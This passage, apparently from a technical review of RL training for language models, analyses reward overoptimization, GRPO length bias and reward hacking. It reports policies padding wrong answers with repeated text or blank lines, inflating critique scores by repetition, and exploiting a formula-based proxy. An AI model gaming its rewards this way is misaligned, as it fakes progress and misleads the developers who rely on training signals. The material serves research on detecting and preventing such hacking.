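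### Less preference training, and none on reasoning tasks

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because retraining them would take substantial computing power and complicate training.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports benchmark scores from before and after the second stage:

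| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| C-SimpleQA (short factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Coding improved over the stage as a whole, but preference rewards were used only in the last 400 steps, after 1,300 steps without them. Those 400 steps could have lowered the Codeforces rating from an earlier peak without the table showing it. The Arena-Hard gain is weak evidence of greater helpfulness because DeepSeek had labelled its preference data with that benchmark's prompt format, so the benchmark and the reward model may share blind spots.

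### Gao's overoptimization curve

Limiting preference training to 400 steps is a form of early stopping, which means ending a run before the proxy reward and the true reward diverge too far. The classic evidence for early stopping comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which predates GRPO and used PPO.

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every point of many runs, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

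They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

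$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ (α and β in the original) depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $a$ means a steeper initial rise, and a larger $b$ means an earlier decline. In the reinforcement-learning runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $b$ was smaller for larger proxies. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

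Random errors in the proxy would slow progress but could not by themselves make the gold reward fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. The gold reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the answers that training favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, which may still score longer answers higher at lengths where the extra text no longer helps.

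### Where true reward peaks

The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is where its slope is zero:

$$a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*}=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R^{*}=b\,d^{*}$$

With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d^{*}=e^{1.5}\approx4.48$, which is a KL divergence of 20.1. The table compares this curve with one for a slightly worse reward model, with $b=0.5$.

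| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward, $b=0.4$ | Gold reward, $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.63 | **1.36** |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | **1.79** | 1.12 |
| 64.0 | 8.00 | 1.35 | −0.32 |
| 148.4 | 12.18 | 0.00 | −3.05 |

Raising $b$ by a quarter moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20.1 to 7.4. A developer who always stopped at 20.1 would get the largest possible gain with the first reward model, but 18% less than the largest possible gain with the second. At a divergence of 64, the policy trained with the second reward model is worse than the model it started from.

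Fitting $a$ and $b$ requires measurements of true reward, so the proxy reward alone is not enough. A developer who has those measurements can stop training when true reward starts to fall, without using the formula.

### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 served as the true reward. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. As with R1, the policy could still exploit the preference signal in other ways after the length correction.

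Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of preference pairs, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward a proxy could deliver grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Their theory implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with $\log M$, so each doubling of the data adds only about 0.7.

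For R1's 66,000 pairs, $\log M$ is 11.1, but this number can't be used as a stopping point. The theory also includes a term for how well the preference data carries over to new prompts, which nobody has measured for R1. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, leaving policy training to future work. In the 2022 experiments, PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it.

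*Better Call Reward* provides a closer test under GRPO, although its proxy was a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal terms and words. Over 476 steps, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward hovered around zero. The true reward lacked the initial rise in Gao's curve, so there was no clear peak at which to stop training early. The run had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, twenty times the weight in R1's first stage, but it did not prevent the hacking.

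The true reward in that experiment also showed little of the damage. It gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On 320 held-out questions, the untrained model answered 50% correctly and 40% incorrectly, for an average reward of 0.10. After training, it answered 7% correctly and 4% incorrectly, for an average of 0.03. The average fell by only 0.07, although the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. A stopping rule based on the average could have missed this collapse, which the share of correct answers would have shown clearly.

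### Is a KL limit a good stopping rule?

The case for a KL limit is strongest when a team repeats the same training recipe. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. When they added a KL penalty, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

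Reusing a limit in a different recipe is much harder to justify, because even the units vary. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) sets its main limit at about 0.3 per token, where helpfulness began to drop across the models it tested, while the 2022 curve uses the divergence over a whole answer. At 0.3 per token, a 200-token answer totals 60 and a 1,000-token answer totals 300, so the total can grow just because answers get longer.

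R1's training log would have been a poor basis for such a limit, because DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model, which reset the measured divergence to zero. Replacing the reference model may do no harm. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a run with regular replacements and a KL weight of 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward as a run without them at 0.06, but a significantly higher gold reward.

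KL divergence also does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If every accepted answer gets a reward of 1, correct answers and successful exploits therefore become more likely by the same factor. For example, if the reference model produces 40% correct answers, 10% successful exploits and 50% rejected answers, the ratio of correct answers to exploits stays at four to one for any $\beta$.

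Such a penalty helps if training would otherwise make exploits more common among the accepted answers, but it does harm if training would make them rarer. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was suppressing the exploit, but raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

A direct check for hacking can be a better trigger for stopping training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector flagged hacking. With Llama2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, this gave higher win rates than training with the same kind of reward model and a KL penalty. GPT-4 also helped to identify hacked answers, so the comparison would be more convincing with a different judge.

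For a run like R1's, the most defensible rule is to score each checkpoint on tasks the reward model does not grade, and to keep the last checkpoint before those scores begin a sustained fall. Codeforces served this purpose for coding, but general requests would need a separate check, such as human ratings of a sample of responses. Early stopping also limits how much a model can learn from an imperfect reward. DeepSeek trained for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward, and it calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

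## Length growth caused by the loss formula or by better reasoning

In chat training, answers can grow longer because a reward model overrates long ones. Even without that flaw, the way GRPO averages its loss over tokens can lengthen answers, which wastes tokens. Answers can also grow because the model learns to work through the extra steps that hard problems often need, which is an improvement. Both of these causes produce the same rising curve of average length.

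### What dividing by length does

Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's own length, so a long answer counts as much as a short one. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1. In each pair, one answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000.

| Answer | Advantage | Length | Advantage per token |
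|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1 | 100 | +0.010 |
| Correct, long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 100 | −0.010 |

Each token of the 1,000-token wrong answer, including the special token that ends it, gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the 100-token one gets. Training therefore discourages the policy from stopping a wrong answer at 100 tokens ten times as strongly as from stopping it at 1,000. When the answer is correct, training encourages stopping at 100 tokens ten times as strongly as stopping at 1,000. This pushes the policy towards long wrong answers and short correct ones.

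The gradient shows the same thing. Leaving out the clip and the KL term, the first update on a batch follows

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the policy's probability of the whole answer $o_i$. An ordinary policy gradient has $A_i$ in place of $A_i/T_i$. GRPO thus trains as if an answer's score were its advantage divided by its length, which ranks the four answers in the order of the table. Zero-variance groups add nothing to this pressure.

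### Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described this bias and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It replaces the answer's length in the formula with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, and stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Apart from the clip, this gives the ordinary policy gradient with the group's mean reward as the baseline.

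"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from MATH, a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. With both algorithms, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, with no loss of accuracy.

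A second comparison used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics. GRPO raised both its accuracy and its answer length, which researchers often take as a sign that the model is learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with much less growth in length. The paper shows these results as curves without token counts, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

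Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the second change could also affect length. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.24 when one is correct and 0.50 when eight are. Dividing by it roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder prompt, and hard prompts tend to draw longer answers. A run that removed only the length division would separate the two effects.

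Switching to PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division makes no difference.

### Five ways to combine the tokens

DAPO, which also resamples groups whose answers all get the same reward, averages the loss over all tokens in a group at once. GSPO, the algorithm in Weng and colleagues' chat experiments, computes one probability ratio per answer (the geometric mean of its token ratios) and clips the whole answer. Its gradient still includes the division by length. LUSPO (Liu, Yin and colleagues, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, 2026) cancels that division by multiplying each answer's GSPO loss by its length.

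The table compares how strongly each rule weights a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer that have the same advantage and come from the same group.

| Rule | Divisor for each token's loss | Weight per token, short : long | Weight of whole answer, short : long | Unit of clipping | Divides advantage by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | group size × answer's own length | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | token | yes |
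| GSPO | group size × answer's own length | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | answer | yes |
| DAPO | total tokens in the group | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 | token | yes |
| Dr. GRPO | group size × a constant | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 | token | no |
| LUSPO | group size | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 | answer | yes |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens within a group equally, but DAPO's divisor varies between groups. Under DAPO, a token in a group that averages 5,000 tokens per answer gets a fifth of the weight of a token in a group that averages 1,000.

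Two runs that are both called GRPO may use different loss formulas. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by answer length, while *DeepSeek-R1* gives an objective with one ratio for the whole answer and no length division. Taken literally, the *DeepSeek-R1* version has no length bias of this kind. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that verl, a widely used training library, averages over all tokens by default, as DAPO does. Developers therefore need to check the loss setting in their own code to know which formula a run uses.

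### The case against averaging over all tokens

Removing the length division has the side effect of giving more weight to the correct or the wrong answers, whichever are longer on average. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 500 tokens and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens. GRPO's rule gives the two sets equal total weight, but DAPO's gives two thirds of the weight to the wrong answers because they contain two thirds of the tokens. Huang and colleagues call this "sign-length coupling". Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages the token losses separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set.

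They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, changing only the aggregation rule. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model and training set | GRPO's rule | DAPO's rule | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
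| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's rule achieved higher accuracy than DAPO's in three of the four settings, so dividing by length does not necessarily lower accuracy. But most of the differences are small, and the table has only one result per setting.

Huang and colleagues also observed that the loss drifted well above zero under DAPO's rule and stayed near zero under the other two. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. In the group above, DAPO's loss is about 0.33 before any update because the wrong answers contain more tokens. The ordinary policy gradient, which Liu, Chen and colleagues set out to restore, also sums over tokens, so it includes what Huang and colleagues count as a bias.

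The objection may matter more for agents, models that use tools over many steps. *EviRover* (2026) points out that an agent's record grows with every repeated search and failed attempt. Averaging over all tokens lets a few very long records dominate the update.

### How large is the effect?

Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias minor in GRPO because correct and wrong answers have opposite effects on length, of about equal strength. The fact that advantages sum to zero within every group supports this reasoning.

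They expect a larger effect in GSPO because its clip discards whole answers. Their clipping limits, 0.002 below a ratio of 1 and 0.0025 above it, remove more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the length division favours the shorter ones. In an experiment on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO when only the loss was changed. The experiment did not include GRPO without the length division, so the claim that the division has only a minor effect in GRPO is argued but not tested.

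In LUSPO, removing the division by length from GSPO made answers much longer, and accuracy rose too. At first this looks like the reverse of the results with Dr. GRPO.

| Model | Rule | Tokens per answer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
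| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

A likely explanation is that once every token counts equally, answer length depends on whether long answers tend to earn more reward. If they are more often wrong, their tokens now receive the full penalty and answers get shorter, whereas if they are more often correct, their tokens receive full credit and answers get longer. The training data can change which of these happens. In the image experiments, answers from the model trained with GSPO got shorter on one dataset but longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added mathematics problems that require more complex reasoning.

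Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then substantially longer, while correct answers grew only slightly. When they trained on correct answers alone, both kinds stayed at about the same length.

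This result links the growth to training on wrong answers, but not specifically to the length division, because the experiments did not include GRPO without it. Training on correct answers alone stopped the growth but reached only 53.6% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for GRPO.

*R2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller example from the first 100 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Between step 100 of a GRPO run and a later checkpoint, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct answer stayed at 212.

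The increase is in the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. The paper's GRPO models answered 81% and 89% of GSM8K correctly, so a sample of 100 would contain only about 10 to 20 wrong answers. A few long ones could account for the extra 14 tokens. The paper's method generates training answers with an extra output layer to make them more varied. It still used the length division, yet its wrong answers stayed at 282 tokens, so the division doesn't lengthen wrong answers in every setup.

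Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested whether dividing the loss by response length matters for accuracy. They trained models on only correct answers, only wrong answers, or both, then repeated the comparison with a version of GRPO that had no length bias. The performance trends were the same. In the original experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% on AIME 2024 when trained only on wrong answers, close to the 36.4% it scored when trained on both.

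These findings are compatible. If correct and wrong answers in a group have similar lengths, the opposing pressures largely cancel in the overall average. The policy can still learn to continue when its reasoning looks wrong and to finish when it looks right. The bias would then show up as a widening gap in length between wrong and correct answers, even if the average length barely changes.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: longer answers and better results

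DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example of length growth alongside real improvement. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with reinforcement learning alone. The reward came from rules that checked the final answer and the format, and nothing in it favoured length. Over 10,400 steps, average answer length on the training problems rose steadily, and accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

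Until step 8,200, DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. An answer that reaches the limit stops before its final result, so it gets no credit even if the reasoning so far is sound. With the higher limit, some of these answers could finish, which suggests that the extra tokens helped produce correct answers. Part of the jump in length would have happened even if the extra tokens hadn't helped, because the old limit had been cutting off the longest answers.

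The accuracy gain is strong evidence that the model improved, but it does not show that the model needed all the added text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no run with the same reward and a different aggregation rule. It is also unclear whether the loss contributed to the growth, because the paper's printed formula omits the length division.

DeepSeek cites R1-Zero's growing use of reflection, including a sudden rise in the word "wait", as a sign of more advanced reasoning. However, Liu, Chen and colleagues found such reflection in the base model's answers before any reinforcement learning. It became more common in R1-Zero, but answers that contained it were not necessarily more accurate. Accuracy on problems outside the training set is therefore a better guide to reasoning ability than the amount of visible reflection.

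### Longer reasoning helps only up to a point

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured how much length is useful. They trained three models with several length-control methods at different strengths, so the resulting policies differed in average length but were otherwise trained the same way. In many cases, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then levelled off or fell.

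On AIME 2024, the best length-controlled version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version without length control, which used DAPO's aggregation rule, scored 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the version without length control did as well as the best controlled one or slightly better. Each score comes from a separately trained policy, so these results do not show that accuracy fell during a single run.

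Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and measured "mode accuracy", the share of problems for which the most common answer was correct. Mode accuracy kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of individual answers stalled or fell. The longer policies' other answers were more scattered.

Suppose two policies each answer the same two problems ten times. The short-answer policy gets the first problem right nine times and the second twice, and on the second it gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Its accuracy is 55% and its mode accuracy is 50%. The long-answer policy gets the first right six times and the second four times, and no single wrong answer is as common as the right one on either problem. Its accuracy is 50%, but its mode accuracy is 100%. The long-answer policy is therefore better under majority voting, even though a single answer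 from it is less likely to be right.

Extra length beyond the peak is length inflation if the designers want one good answer at a time. It is not reward hacking when the verifier grades answers correctly, because the policy has not exploited a flaw in the reward.

### Separating the causes

The first step is to log length separately for correct and wrong answers. If wrong answers lengthen while correct ones stay the same or shorten, the loss formula is a plausible cause, though two other effects can produce a similar pattern.

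- **The set of wrong answers changes.** Suppose a model answers easy problems in 200 tokens and hard ones in 600, and gets equal numbers of both wrong. Its wrong answers average 400 tokens. Once it solves the easy problems, the average rises to 600 although no answer has become longer. Comparing lengths on the same prompts, and only where the model is wrong at both checkpoints, avoids this error.
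- **Some answers hit the token limit.** Twenty wrong answers of 300 tokens and one that runs to a limit of 8,192 average 676 tokens. The median stays at 300, so it is worth logging the median and the share of answers that reach the limit.

The second step is to continue training from the same checkpoint in two runs with the same reward, prompts and settings. One run keeps dividing each response's loss by its length, and the other divides by a constant instead. Both should treat the standard deviation in the same way, so that only the divisor differs. The constant should be close to the current average length, because a much larger one shrinks the gradient and could slow training for an unrelated reason.

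The likely results, when one cause dominates, are as follows:

| Cause of growth | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Accuracy on an independent check | Effect of removing the length division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss formula | longer | same or shorter | little change | growth slows or stops |
| Useful reasoning | often longer | longer | rises | growth continues |
| Reward that favours length | longer | longer | flat or falls | growth continues |

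In the experiment, answers keep growing whether the reasoning is useful or the reward favours length, so the result does not show which is the cause. The independent accuracy check distinguishes the two causes.

Length growth in a single run can also have more than one cause. Suppose answers start at 800 tokens and reach 1,400 with the length division but only 1,100 without it, while accuracy rises equally in both runs. The loss formula then accounts for about half of the 600-token increase. Repeating both runs with different random seeds would show whether the 300-token difference exceeds the normal variation between runs.

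## Repetition, filler and empty answers under length and format rewards

Some developers reward length because hard problems can need long reasoning. A length reward counts tokens regardless of what they contain, so a policy can earn it by repeating itself or adding blank lines. Rewards for format or a correct label don't score the rest of the answer, so the answer can shrink to almost nothing.

### The cosine reward

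*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a length reward that led to repetition. The team used PPO, not GRPO, to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They had first fine-tuned both models on long solutions written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview.

When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, answers grew until many exceeded the token limit, and accuracy on the training problems fell. This was a collapse rather than reward hacking, because the reward measured accuracy and so it fell too.

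To steady the length, Yeo and colleagues introduced the "cosine reward", which depends on both correctness and length:

$$R(L)=r_{\text{end}}+\frac{1}{2}\,(r_{\text{start}}-r_{\text{end}})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length and $L_{\max}$ is the limit, 14,336 tokens in the main runs. The reward moves smoothly from $r_{\text{start}}$ for a very short answer to $r_{\text{end}}$ for one just under the limit. It falls from 2 to 1 for correct answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. Any answer that reaches the limit gets −10.

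| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

Below the length limit, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, and a shorter correct answer scores higher than a longer one. Wrong answers score higher when they are longer, because Yeo and colleagues wanted the model to keep reasoning when it was unlikely to have found the solution. But the extra tokens raise the score whether or not they contain any reasoning.

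The incentive to pad is strong. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and padding doesn't change $p$. Stretching every answer from very short to just under the limit costs 1 point for each correct answer and gains 10 points for each wrong one. The average reward therefore rises whenever

$$10\,(1-p) > p,\qquad\text{that is, } p<\frac{10}{11}\approx 91\%.$$

Both curves have the same shape, so the same threshold applies to any smaller increase in length. Padding raises the expected reward on every problem that the policy solves less than about 91% of the time, and raises it most on problems the policy never solves. This agrees with Yeo and colleagues, who observed more upward pressure on length and more repetition when training accuracy was low.

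### Two runs, with and without a repetition penalty

After enough training under the cosine reward, the Llama model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating text, without learning to solve them. Yeo and colleagues compared two runs from the same fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Both used the cosine reward, 16 answers per problem and a KL weight of 0.01, but only one penalized repeated $n$-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens.

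The penalty works as follows.

1. A window of $N$ tokens moves through the answer, one token at a time.
2. At each position, the algorithm checks whether the same $N$ tokens have already occurred in that answer.
3. If they have, every token in the window gets a penalty $P$.
4. The algorithm adds the sequence to its record and moves the window on.

The penalty doesn't apply to the first copy of a passage. Penalties from overlapping windows don't add up, so each token is penalized at most once. Yeo and colleagues set $N$ to 40 and $P$ to −0.05. A repeated passage of 1,000 tokens therefore lowers the reward by 50 points in total, whereas 1,000 extra tokens raise a wrong answer's cosine reward by about 1.1 points at most.

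The check only catches exact repeats. A policy can avoid the penalty by repeating a paragraph and changing a number every 30 tokens, so that no 40-token window recurs. A smaller $N$ would catch this, but it would also penalise ordinary mathematics, which often repeats short expressions.

The run with the penalty gave shorter answers and was more accurate on the benchmarks. Yeo and colleagues show these results as charts, without scores, and don't report how much of the text was repeated, but the comparison is still good evidence that the extra length was waste.

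Their other sign of hacking, a fall in how often the model wrote "alternatively", is less convincing because the count can also rise when reasoning gets worse. The word often marks a switch to a new approach, and it became rarer in the run under the cosine reward. In another experiment, a change to how PPO spreads the correctness reward over earlier tokens made the model drop its approaches too quickly. The count rose, and accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) ended at 47.9%, below the 50.4% of the model before reinforcement learning.

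### Where to apply the penalty

PPO can give each token its own reward, so Yeo and colleagues could also choose how far back to apply the penalty for a repetition. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a token $k$ positions before the repeated one receives $\gamma^k$ of the penalty. If $\gamma = 1$, every earlier token receives the full penalty, but if $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 100 positions earlier receives 37% of it, and one 500 positions earlier receives less than 1%.

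They compared three values in a set of smaller runs:

| Discount on the repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that a lower discount factor enforces the penalty more effectively, presumably because it shows the model where the repetition happened. The scores support only a mild discount, since a factor of 0.999 beat 1 on three of the four benchmarks but 0.99 did worse than 1 on three. The main run with the penalty used 0.99.

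### What carries over to GRPO

The incentive to pad wrong answers carries over to GRPO because it comes from the reward, not from PPO. It may also affect more prompts, since a group of four wrong answers has zero reward variance under a 0/1 reward, but under the cosine reward one of them clearly scores highest.

The table shows this calculation for four wrong answers. The last two columns show the results if the 10,752-token answer contains a repeated 1,000-token passage and its score includes the full 50-point penalty.

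| Wrong answer | Cosine reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 tokens | −8.54 | −0.69 | −8.54 | +0.54 |
| 7,168 tokens | −5.00 | +0.38 | −5.00 | +0.72 |
| 10,752 tokens | −1.46 | +1.45 | −51.46 | −1.72 |
| limit reached | −10.00 | −1.13 | −10.00 | +0.46 |

Without the penalty, GRPO reinforces the longest wrong answer that stays under the limit. Adding the penalty makes GRPO suppress that answer but reinforce the other three, including the one that reached the limit.

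The penalty doesn't transfer unchanged to GRPO because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so penalizing a loop equally penalizes the sound reasoning before it. A GRPO run needs either a much smaller penalty or a separate penalty term for each token.

### Two measures of repetition

A developer can measure repetition in the sampled text without penalising it. The repeated n-gram share is the fraction of n-grams that have already occurred in the same answer:

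$$\text{repeated n-gram share}=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

The longest repeated substring ratio is the length of the longest passage that appears at least twice in an answer, divided by the answer's length. The version used here counts only copies that do not overlap.

Take two invented answers of 15 words each. Answer A is "add two and three to get five so add two and three to get five". Answer B consists of "check it again" five times over. With words as tokens and $n = 3$, the measures come out as follows:

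| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word sequences | 13 | 13 |
| Distinct sequences | 8 | 3 |
| Repeated n-gram share | 5/13 = 38% | 10/13 = 77% |
| Longest repeated passage | 7 words | 6 words |
| Longest repeated substring ratio | 7/15 = 47% | 6/15 = 40% |

The n-gram share is higher for the short loop in B, while the substring ratio is higher for the single copied passage in A, so it makes sense to log both. With $N = 40$, the penalty of Yeo and colleagues would miss both answers, since neither contains 40 words.

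Either number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because models repeat themselves before fine-tuning too. In one comparison, n-gram repetition was 11.51 for the base model, 13.58 after training on a rubric reward (a judge's score against a list of criteria) and 7.52 after training with a curriculum method. Most of the repetition after rubric training was therefore already present in the base model, and the reward increased it by about 18%. The curriculum method reduced it by about a third from the base model's level.

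### Blank lines and repeated steps

GRPO runs show the same behaviour. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) trained small vision-language models, with about 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about charts. One part of the reward gave a point for an answer of 150 to 400 tokens, and some policies reached that length by printing newline characters or repeating reasoning steps.

This usually happened early in training and could cause a sudden collapse from which the policy never recovered. Sinha and colleagues note that such a policy still maximises the reward. They don't report how many runs or answers were affected.

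Filler appeared even though their version of GRPO should have weakened the incentive to add it. This version divides by the group's standard deviation only when that exceeds 1. If one padded answer in a group of four earns the extra point and the rewards are otherwise tied, its advantage is 0.75, compared with 1.73 under the standard formula.

Sinha and colleagues now gave half a point to an answer of at least 100 tokens, so that a model that usually wrote short answers could lengthen them gradually. They also withheld the length reward from any answer with more than five newlines in a row. This second rule detects long runs of newlines, but not repeated steps or other filler characters.

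### A critique model that repeats its best point

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), repetition earned a reward for content rather than length. The policy was a generative reward model, a language model that compares two answers, writes a critique and names the better one. GRPO training rewarded it for naming the right answer (the outcome reward) and for writing a critique that resembled a human's (the process reward).

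Wang and colleagues first measured how closely a critique resembled the human's by recall, the share of the human's points that appear in the critique. The policy learned to list too many points, because recall doesn't penalize wrong ones. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

They then switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the policy's points that match the human's. After long training, the policy began to repeat identical critiques and its answers became excessively long. The process reward climbed while the outcome reward fell, which made the exploit visible in the training log.

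Repetition can raise F1 if the grader counts each copy as a separate point. Suppose the human made two points, and the policy makes four, of which one matches. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so

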